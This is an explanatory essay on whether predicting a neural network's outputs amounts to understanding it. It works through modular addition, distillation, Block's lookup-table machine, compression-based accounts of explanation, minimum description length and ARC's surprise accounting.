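# Does predicting a neural network's outputs amount to understanding them, and what does simplicity add?

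## Three ways to predict a network's outputs perfectly

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Numbers called weights determine those steps. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the wanted ones. The people who build a network therefore know how they trained it, but usually not what method it uses to produce its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out that method from the weights and the network's internal activity. People in the field often have to judge whether someone who can predict a network's outputs thereby understands them. A common answer is that prediction counts as understanding only when the predictor is simpler than the network.

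Addition modulo 113 is a good test case because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It works like a clock with 113 hours, where counting starts again from 0 on reaching 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest. For each sum, the network scores every possible answer from 0 to 112, and the answer with the highest score is its output. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on sums it hadn't been trained on rose to nearly 100%. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), five networks trained the same way all got every sum right.

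Take one of those five, and suppose that three people each claim to have something that predicts it.

One way is to use a copy of the network's weights. The matrix sizes that Nanda and colleagues list add up to about 227,000 weights. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports a similar count, about 220,000, for a similar network working modulo 97. At 32 bits per weight, the copy takes up a little over 7 million bits.

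Another has a lookup table, which lists the output for every input. If the sums are in a fixed order, the table only has to store the answers. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities, so it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits. The whole table takes about 87,000 bits, less than an eightieth of the size of the copy.

The last person has a rule: add the two numbers, and if the total is 113 or more, subtract 113.

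The copy, the table and the rule agree with the network on all 12,769 sums, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Yet hardly anyone would call the copy an explanation, and the table is little better. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the term "null interpretation" for what a researcher learns by running one layer of such a network on every possible input and recording the results. This gives no understanding of how the layer works inside.

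A table can't predict the entries it is missing, because no entry gives any information about another. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) describes a predictor that stores the answers to 3,830 of the sums and gives a default answer for the other 8,939. Over five random selections of stored sums, it got between 0.76% and 0.91% of the missing sums right, about the same as blind guessing (1 in 113, or 0.88%). Someone who had spotted the rule in those 3,830 sums would have got the rest right too. But the full table has no missing entries, so no question about modulo-113 sums can distinguish it from the rule, and whatever makes the rule better lies in how each is constructed.

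### Training one network on another's outputs

Another kind of predictor is a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a different network, usually a larger one. Engineers routinely do this and call it distillation. The original network is the teacher and the imitator is the student. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the name and the method most people still use in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

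In ordinary training, a picture of a BMW is labeled only "BMW". A trained teacher gives a probability to every category. "Garbage truck" may get a very low probability, but it still gets many times more than "carrot". Unlike the label, these small probabilities carry information about which things the teacher treats as alike. In distillation, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues call soft targets.

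There is a practical snag. A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and the rest is too small to influence the student's training. Hinton and colleagues deal with this through a setting called temperature, T. If the teacher's raw score for category i is zᵢ, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the raw scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At the normal setting of T = 1, the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5, they are about 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but the two smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from. The student trains at the high temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards.

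Matching a teacher's soft targets can greatly reduce a small network's errors. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft targets. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its overall tendency to answer "3" too rarely, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

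Hinton and colleagues argue that people had been slow to try this because they identified a network's knowledge with its particular weights. They propose treating the knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", which can be preserved in a different form. That definition is sensible for an engineer who wants the same behaviour on a cheaper machine. It is awkward as an account of understanding, because it implies that the copy, the table and the rule all contain exactly the same knowledge of addition modulo 113.

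### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is how often a model's output matches the correct answer. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a student's output matches its teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. The two are easy to confuse because a student with a good teacher tends to score well on both. The invented results below show the difference.

| Sum (modulo 113) | Correct answer | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
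|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 55 + 71 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 112 + 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 + 20 | 7 | 7 | **9** | 7 |
| 60 + 60 | 7 | **6** | 7 | **6** |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fidelity to the teacher | | | 60% | 100% |

Student B reproduces the teacher's mistake. Student A is as accurate as the teacher but gets a different sum wrong, so anyone who used it to find the teacher's mistake would look in the wrong place.

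Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measure fidelity in both ways the definition allows. One measure is the share of inputs on which teacher and student give the same top answer. The other, which is stricter, compares their full sets of probabilities. The choice matters even for modular addition, where all three predictors are perfect only if "output" means the network's answer. The copy reproduces all 113 of the network's scores for each sum, but the rule and the 87,000-bit table give only the top-scoring answer. A table of every score would need about 1.44 million numbers, more than six times as many as the network has weights.

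Stanton and colleagues also warn that accuracy alone can produce fairly high fidelity. A model that is right 75% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was trained on the other. At 100% accuracy the two measures are identical, so the modular-addition example cannot be used to distinguish them. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students never reached 100% agreement with their teachers. In distilled language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. On two sets of arithmetic problems, closer agreement went with worse performance.

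A further property, faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches the computation inside the model, beyond its outputs. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, a 2023 workshop paper by Wu, Lubana and colleagues, points out that a network can often recognise an object either by its shape or by its usual background. A student that relies on backgrounds can match a teacher that relies on shapes as long as each object appears against its usual background. Wu and colleagues therefore change one feature at a time and check whether teacher and student still respond alike.

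That is a better test than agreement on ordinary pictures, but it still compares outputs, and modular addition has no untried inputs left. Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that networks which give the same answers can run different algorithms, both of which turn the numbers into angles on a circle. The add-and-subtract rule predicts every answer from both kinds of network but doesn't describe how either kind works inside. To find out which algorithm a network runs, someone has to look inside it. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by overwriting parts of the running network with the values that the account predicted, and the network's accuracy did not change.

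Published work does not use these words consistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys how papers define the properties of explanations and finds that they use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. The survey itself treats "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as two names for one property. A reported fidelity of 95% may therefore refer to matching outputs or matching mechanisms, and readers can tell which only by checking the paper's formula.

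The copy runs exactly the network's computation, so it has perfect faithfulness as well as perfect accuracy and fidelity, yet it explains nothing. It lacks something close to what Subhash and colleagues call compactness, which concerns the mental effort a person needs to take in an explanation. They add that the formulas for compactness mostly come down to some measure of size, which is why simplicity matters here.

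Researchers also build stand-ins to have something smaller to look at. A stand-in is a simplified model or description used in place of all or part of a network in order to study it. It can be a student, a formula or a paragraph of English. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, discuss stand-ins such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. They fit the tree to the network's outputs and score it against those same outputs, so correcting the network's mistakes lowers its score. In their toy example, a tree with seven end points matched the original 92% of the time. A closer match generally requires a bigger tree or a narrower range of inputs. They note that a deep enough tree can be hard to read, despite decision trees' reputation for being readable.

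### Whose understanding?

"Does predicting the outputs amount to understanding them?" combines three questions: whether the network understands its outputs, whether a student model trained on the network understands them, and whether a person with access to the student model understands them.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on the philosophical literature to distinguish understanding in a language model from the understanding a person gains by using one. They accept that the two are linked, since what a person can learn from a model depends partly on how much understanding the model contains. Distillation adds a student network, which may or may not have understanding too.

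The adding network could understand addition, in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, while a perfect imitator of it does not. On their account, a network has the highest grade of understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact mechanism that connects them. If the adding network does this and someone then records its answers in a lookup table, the table will imitate the network perfectly without containing any such mechanism.

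Any understanding a student network has does not automatically pass to its owner. Hinton and colleagues' small digit-recogniser has roughly 1.3 million weights, calculated from its layer sizes, against about 2.4 million for its teacher. It is a little over half the teacher's size but no more readable, so a person who prints out its weights understands no more than before.

The person with the one-line rule understands addition modulo 113 and can predict the network's answer to any sum, but may not know that the network works with angles. They understand the network's outputs if that means knowing why 13 is the right answer to 55 + 71, but perhaps not if it means knowing how the network arrived at that answer.

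Interpretability researchers need an answer because they have to decide when an explanation of a model is finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circuits researchers identify (parts of a network that carry out a recognisable step of its computation) typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study. It also reports that the field has no standard way to judge whether such an explanation is good enough.

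## Philosophical arguments that understanding requires compression

The lookup table for addition modulo 113 resembles, on a small scale, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The paper argues against the view that anything able to behave intelligently is intelligent. People often take the Turing test to express this view. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The view Block rejects implies that a machine able to reply sensibly to anything the judge might type would be intelligent, however it produced its replies.

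Block imagines an hour-long test. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. In his thought experiment, a large team writes out every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would have said, and the machine stores them all. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them, and so on until the hour ends.

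Such a machine would pass the test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. His subject is intelligence, by which he means thought or reason, but the argument also applies to understanding. He compares the machine to a person who speaks only English but could hold a conversation in Chinese using memorised replies, without understanding a word of it.

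Block denies that his argument rules out all intelligent machines. Every program owes its abilities to programmers, but he says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce answers its makers had never considered. He also doesn't require a machine to work the way people do, and he would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently. He says the conversation machine lacks "richness" in how it processes information. This may have something to do with applying abstract principles, but he admits that he can't be more specific.

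Compression could supply the missing detail, since a machine that applies principles needs far less storage than one that lists cases. But Block's own paper also describes a version of the machine that stores the conversations as a branching tree, where those with the same opening share one copy of it. The tree takes up much less space than the list, and he treats the two machines as equally unintelligent.

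### Could the table exist?

Block's machine is logically possible, but nobody could build it. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per character. At five characters a word, 54 words from the judge could take about 2²⁷⁰ different forms, which is more than 10⁸¹. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to store the table even at one atom per entry.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) uses this fact to reply to Block. He accepts that the machine is conceivable, so passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but he argues that passing can still provide overwhelming evidence against memorisation. He borrows the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a questioner who can't check a claim directly keeps asking unpredictable questions until a cheat would almost certainly have failed. A judge can do the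 same with a suspected lookup table. Shieber estimates that even a table that filled the known universe would cover less than a minute of conversation. A machine that keeps passing for an hour must therefore be producing its replies from something far smaller than a list of replies for every possible conversation.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the same point in a 2011 essay to argue that philosophers should care about computational complexity, which studies how fast the resources needed for a task grow with the size of the problem. Shieber, however, claims only to have refuted Block's argument. He leaves open whether a machine that passes the test could be unintelligent for some other reason.

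The size reply also works only when there are too many possible questions for a table to hold. The table for modular addition is so small that the adding network's weights could store it eighty times over, so getting every sum right is not by itself evidence that the network has found any regularity. The evidence is its success on the 70% of sums that it hadn't seen in training. Testing on withheld answers can therefore rule out a table in a small domain, where the limit on size cannot.

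### Fewer facts, shorter descriptions

The positive case for compression comes from the philosophy of science. In 1974 Michael Friedman argued that science gives people understanding by reducing the number of independent facts they have to accept without explanation. For example, people can treat a gas as moving particles and use the laws of motion to derive both that its pressure rises when its volume shrinks and that light gases spread faster than heavy ones. They then no longer have to accept these as two separate facts. Counting facts is difficult, though, because anyone can join two laws with an "and" and call them one. In 1981 Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead, and argued that understanding grows as people derive more conclusions from the same few patterns.

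Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a formula for this kind of unification. If E is an explanation and x₁ to xₙ are observations, they start from

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

The numerator is the probability that the explanation gives to all the observations together. The denominator is what that probability would be if the observations were independent. Unification is the average of this quantity over the possible observations.

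Suppose that, according to an explanation, two clocks always show the same hour, but the hour is unspecified. Each reading then has a probability of 1/12, and so does each matching pair. If the clocks were unrelated, each matching pair would have a probability of 1/144. The first probability for a pair is 12 times the second, and the base-2 logarithm of 12 is about 3.6 bits. This is exactly the number of bits needed to record one clock's reading, so someone who accepts the explanation can save those bits by recording one clock instead of two.

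The mathematician Gregory Chaitin made the connection with compression explicit. He treats a scientific theory as a computer program that prints out the observations. A program as long as the observations explains nothing, because it could simply contain them. The shorter the program, the better the theory, and if no program is shorter than the observations (they have maximal Kolmogorov complexity), there is nothing to comprehend. Daniel Wilkenfeld applied this idea to understanding in 2019. According to the summary in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), his view is that people understand a set of observations when they have a more concise explanation from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones.

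These accounts concern people, but *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) extends the idea to neural networks. Freeborn illustrates it with the planets. Tycho Brahe had accurate records of Mars's past positions and could predict its position a short time ahead by filling in between them. Johannes Kepler could derive the same positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton derived the ellipse from a law of gravity. Freeborn thinks each understood more than the last because each could derive more from a more basic model.

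Pure memorisation is at the bottom of this scale, because its description grows with the amount of data instead of with the complexity of the pattern behind it. In modular addition, for example, doubling the modulus from 113 to 226 increases the lookup table from 87,000 bits to about 400,000, but changes only one number in the add-and-subtract rule.

Freeborn concludes that compression is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding. It isn't sufficient because a network can compress its training data by relying on a coincidence, such as the background an object usually appears against. The resulting description of the training pictures is short but describes the object poorly. His claim that compression is necessary follows almost directly from how he sets up the problem, because he wants an account of understanding that excludes memorisation and defines memorisation as the case with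 no real compression.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and trained networks

If understanding requires a compact description, some networks may be impossible for people to understand. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) take this possibility seriously. An engineer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students learn how that code works. After training, the engineer can read every weight and intermediate value. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog.

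They think the difference is that the code is compact and the trained weights are not. A compact description is useful because people can vary it and apply it to new problems. They write that, at least so far, "compactness is necessary for what we would call a meaningful understanding". They are generalising from experience, and they allow that people or other intelligent beings might find ways to reason about systems that aren't compact.

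Tic-tac-toe and Go illustrate the argument. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. By Lillicrap and Kording's rough estimate, Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, and nobody knows a compact way to judge who is winning. People have long tried to reduce Go to instructions in books, without much success. Lillicrap and Kording think Go has a long tail of useful rules, so a player who had learned any small number of them would still gain a lot from the rest.

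They expect broader abilities to be even harder to compress, because much of what a capable system has to learn is arbitrary detail about the world. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, but these facts don't follow from any general principle. They report that networks that recognise everyday objects in photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed networks were unreadable.

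Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a brain can be summarised the way physics summarises a gas, where temperature and pressure give accurate predictions even though nobody can follow every atom. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep hardly any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects that go back to birth. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists concentrate on how the brain learns. For artificial networks, the equivalent is to study the training code: the network's layout, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights.

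The weakest step in the argument is from the size of Go to the lack of a short description. A simple rule can cover a huge number of cases. There are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to pair up two thousand-digit numbers, far more than Lillicrap and Kording's count of likely Go games, and children learn one method that adds them all. The case for Go therefore rests mostly on nobody having found a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that people may eventually understand a network that recognises photographs, but they also think this may be impossible, and suggest that researchers start looking for ways to prove that it is.

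Their alternative also leaves something out. The adding network's training code is short, and together with the random seed that fixes the starting weights and the choice of training sums, it is enough to recreate all 227,000 weights. The code and seed are therefore a compact, exact description of the network that people can understand line by line. But someone who understood every line still wouldn't know that the network turns numbers into angles. Nanda and colleagues had to discover this by studying the trained weights.

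### Evidence and abilities

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can use a model to understand something even if the model isn't simple or transparent. She starts with Thomas Schelling's very simple 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. He repeated this until no coin had to move, and the board ended up segregated.

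In 1971 the model showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. Nobody had evidence that they did so in real cities, so Sullivan holds that the model couldn't explain real segregation. When some limited evidence arrived about twenty years later, people could learn more from the model, although it was just as simple as before. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it is also the main obstacle to understanding the world with a neural network.

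In her view, complexity often does no harm to understanding. A climate scientist whose model calculates factorials doesn't need to know which of two standard methods the computer uses. People can also learn from Schelling's model without following each coin.

Sullivan's examples are stronger evidence against the idea that simplicity is sufficient for understanding than against the idea that it is necessary. In both cases, people can ignore the details because they don't affect the result, and they keep a short account of what does. Sullivan is also asking how people use a model to understand the world. She accepts that how a network works matters when the aim is to understand the network itself. The network is then the phenomenon, and link uncertainty becomes uncertainty about whether the stand-in is faithful to the network's internal computation, which is the link that needs evidence.

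Other philosophers tie understanding to what a person can do. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) combines several such accounts. To understand why something is the case, a person needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it. Alison Hills's 2016 list of the required abilities includes putting the explanation in one's own words and working out what would follow if the facts were slightly different. None of these conditions concerns the explanation's length, although Beisbart does exclude irrelevant information.

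What-if questions distinguish the rule from the table without any measure of size. Suppose the clock had 114 hours instead of 113. Someone with the rule can work out that 55 + 71 would then give 12, but someone with only the table has no way to adapt its 12,769 answers, which are all for the 113-hour clock.

The copy is harder to exclude, because its owner can answer any what-if question about the network by changing a weight and running the copy again. Henk de Regt's account, which Beisbart also draws on, excludes the owner, who can only calculate, by requiring that people be able to draw conclusions from a theory without exact calculation. People can reason this way with the rule largely because it is short enough to keep in mind, unlike 227,000 weights. So on this account, understanding still depends on compression because human memory is limited. A being with a much larger memory might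 need less compression.

### Explanations inside the network

Beisbart applies his conditions to neural networks that forecast the weather. A person who learns from such a network that a storm is coming doesn't thereby understand why. The network could provide that understanding only if it contained an explanation, and scientists typically don't know whether it does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that networks contain explanations, at least of their own behaviour, and that researchers can extract them. They argue that a network can answer questions it hasn't seen only if it has learned regularities in its training data, and regularities are what make data compressible. So a network that succeeds on new questions must have some internal structure that does more than list cases, and the researcher's task is to describe that structure.

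They use this to define two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness (fidelity) if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also match the network's. The add-and-subtract rule has only behavioural faithfulness.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Lillicrap and Kording that a trained network contains regularities, but disagree about how much remains after compression. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the shortest workable description of a capable network is still too long for anyone to take in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture instead that people can understand most or all of what matters in such a network, given enough time and good enough explanations. They call this conjecture Explanatory Optimism. They offer no argument that it is true, and say that interpretability research will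 fail if it is false. It would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't treat compression as enough for understanding, either. A zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. *Evaluating Explanations* lists simplicity as one virtue alongside accuracy, unification and the ability to make testable predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the field needs some way to choose between explanations, because two teams have published contradictory mechanisms for the same algorithmic task, and both looked valid.

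Even a perfect description of a network may reveal nothing about how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss networks trained to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Tools that highlight the influential parts of an image correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right. These markers had nothing to do with the disease but happened to differ between the sources of the infected and healthy images. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

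Failed predictions revealed that mistake. Oh and Jin then imagine two models that both predict the phenomenon correctly on every possible input, though only one has an internal structure that matches the phenomenon's own. A researcher who has one of them can confirm that its predictions are perfect and that the explanation describes the model correctly. Either model would pass both checks, so the researcher can't use them to determine which model it is. If the explanation also describes the phenomenon, it does so by luck.

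Oh and Jin don't consider simplicity, but adding it to the checks wouldn't help. Like the other two checks, the length of a model's description doesn't depend on how the phenomenon works inside, and the model with the wrong structure could easily have the shorter description. Distillation creates the same problem when the phenomenon is a network. Even if a student agrees with its teacher on every input, a short, faithful explanation of the student may still be false of the teacher. But researchers can inspect the teacher's internals to check, which is harder to do with a disease.

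### Is compression necessary or sufficient?

Three examples count against Chaitin's view that compression is comprehension, the only view on which compression is sufficient for understanding. The zip file is short but explains nothing. The training code is also short, but it doesn't reveal how the adding network adds. The add-and-subtract rule is even shorter, but it describes a method the network doesn't use.

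Whether understanding requires compression depends on whose premises one accepts. Freeborn defines understanding so that it does, for networks as well as people. Lillicrap and Kording treat compression as necessary based on what people have managed so far. On the ability accounts, people need it because they can't keep much in mind at once. Sullivan denies that the models people use to understand the world must be compressed, though her examples still rely on short accounts of what matters.

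In any domain as large as conversation, a successful predictor has to compress, because a complete lookup table would be too large to exist. Even an exact copy of a language model compresses, since it is vastly smaller than a list of the model's possible replies. The claim that understanding requires compression therefore doesn't separate understanding from prediction in such domains, unless the amount or kind of compression also matters.

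## How the simplicity of an explanation is measured

The standard theoretical measure of how far data can be compressed is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops.

One line of Python prints the adding network's answers to all 12,769 sums:

`print([(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)])`

The % symbol gives the remainder after division. The line has 58 characters, so at 8 bits per character it takes up 464 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the answers is at most 464 bits, since a shorter program might exist. This complexity depends on the programming language, since some languages have no symbol for remainders. Switching languages changes the complexity by no more than the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for a billion bits of data, but here the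 translator could easily be longer than the program.

Kolmogorov complexity can't rank the copy, the table and the rule, because it is a property of the data, not of any particular description of the data. The one-line program prints exactly the table's entries, so the 87,000-bit table also has a complexity of at most 464 bits. The copy's complexity is also far below the size of its weights, because its training code and random seed are enough to recreate them. If the code has 100 lines of 40 characters, that is 32,000 bits (leaving out the software libraries it uses), compared with over 7 million for the weights. The program would have to repeat the whole training run before it printed anything, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time.

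### The two-part code

To compare descriptions as people actually write them, statisticians use a two-part code:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

The first part is the length of the model. The second is the number of extra bits someone with the model would need to recover the data exactly, which is zero if the model predicts everything correctly. The principle of minimum description length is to prefer the model with the smallest total. Here the data are the network's answers to every sum:

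| Description | L(model) | L(data given model) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 87,000 | 87,000 |
| Exact copy | 7.3 million | 0 | 7.3 million |
| Lookup table | 87,000 | 0 | 87,000 |
| "Add the two numbers" | 416 | 43,200 | 43,600 |
| Add, then subtract 113 if needed | 464 | 0 | 464 |

The table does no better than having no model, because it only moves the data from the second part to the first. The copy does far worse. "Add the two numbers" is correct for the 6,441 sums whose total is below 113. For the other 6,328 it gives a number that can't be right, so the reader knows which answers need correcting and needs 6.8 bits for each. The rule therefore saves about half the bits needed with no model.

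These totals match the intuition that the rule explains the answers and the other two predictors don't. But they depend on what counts as the data. If the data are the network's 113 scores for every sum, at 32 bits per score, a plain list takes about 46 million bits. The copy reproduces all the scores in 7.3 million bits. The rule only identifies the highest score, which saves at most 6.8 bits per sum and leaves nearly all of the 46 million bits to be listed. By this measure the copy is by far the shortest of the three descriptions, even though it explains nothing.

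### The program or the record of running it

Some interpretability researchers doubt that an explanation should be compared with the length of the network. Lucius Bushnaq wrote in an online post that the field's interest in trading precision against description length was premature. He said he didn't understand how GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, could talk at all, much as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla could move. A shorter blueprint of the car wouldn't help the scholar. Bushnaq wanted the equivalent of the principle of the combustion engine, and ultimately a sketch of a program that he could write by hand and that could talk.

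Jason Gross, who works on using mathematical proofs to test interpretability research, replied in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies* that the length to start from is that of the brute-force explanation, not the blueprint. He takes the brute-force explanation to be "the program trace of running the network on every datapoint" in its training data, rather than a list of the network's weights. A trace is the full step-by-step record of a computation. In his view, the explanation of the network's behaviour has to be shortened, since the program is already short.

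The two lengths are very different for the adding network. Each sum uses nearly every weight in at least one multiplication, so running all 12,769 sums takes more than 2 billion multiplications. Writing down the result of each multiplication in 32 bits would take more than 60 billion bits, thousands of times the length of the copy.

An explanation can shorten this record without shortening the network. Suppose someone with a copy of the network wants to know how many of the 12,769 sums have the answer 7. If the copy is all they have, they must run it on every sum and count. But if they know the network follows the add-and-subtract rule, they can reason that, for each first number, exactly one second number gives 7, so there must be 113 such sums.

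*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, measures simplicity by the length of a proof about how well a network performs, where length means the amount of computation needed to check the proof. Slides on Gross's website, *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, apply the idea to the explanation "I ran the model". This explanation is completely faithful, but the slides call it useless for many applications because it is too long.

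Gross also responded to the Corolla example. If the scholar knew that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal and that petrol burns and expands, a frame-by-frame account of the car's motion would eventually convince him that it could move. His only remaining task would be to hold the whole account in his head. People already know the equivalent facts about a neural network, which are how its individual arithmetic operations work.

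I̶n̶ ̶e̶f̶f̶e̶c̶t̶,̶ 

Gross wants a complete account of what the network does, short enough to check, while Bushnaq would settle for a principle that leaves almost everything out. Knowing such a principle barely shortens a two-part code. Someone who knows how combustion engines work, for example, still needs nearly the whole blueprint to reproduce a Corolla. This counts against using bits to measure what Bushnaq wants, since the principle is what the scholar lacks. But nobody knows whether a program short enough to write by hand could talk well, and Lillicrap and Kording's argument about Go is a reason to doubt it.

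### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has a measure that combines an explanation's length with what it leaves unexplained. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* starts with why ARC thinks proofs are unworkable for large networks. A proof about a network has to allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction between its parts, even the irrelevant ones.

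ARC prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure until someone points it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but people who know of no pattern in the digits can treat them as random, estimate one tenth, and revise the estimate if a pattern turns up.

To score such an explanation, ARC asks how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who has it:

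Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts things that "just worked out" for no apparent reason, such as a pattern that could easily have been different. The second part measures how unlikely the behaviour would be by chance, given the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The formula has the same form as the two-part code, except that it counts bits only for claims about the network, not for the network itself.

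ARC's worked example is a circuit with 8 inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves each have 7 AND or OR gates and some NOT gates. Both halves receive the same 8 inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The gates look randomly arranged, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

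Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs is equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is one bit per input, or 256 bits in total.

A first explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107.25 bits.

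The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so the pattern takes 15 bits to specify. Under this pattern, matching signals start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1.

The signals stay opposite when one of two matching gates is an AND and the other is an OR, but ARC treats them as uncorrelated when both gates are the same kind. Someone who hasn't looked at the gates has to assume that each case is equally likely, so the correlation halves at every layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The chance of a TRUE from the final gate rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits.

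The last step is to compare the gates. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is then the negation of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
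|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The two halves are negations | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC's researcher built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR gate. The circuit has no other structure, so 23 bits is very probably the best possible score.

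Describing the pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits and removed only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. A researcher who judged the pattern by its score might have dropped it, although the full explanation depends on it. Surprise accounting is therefore better for comparing finished explanations than for deciding which patterns to investigate.

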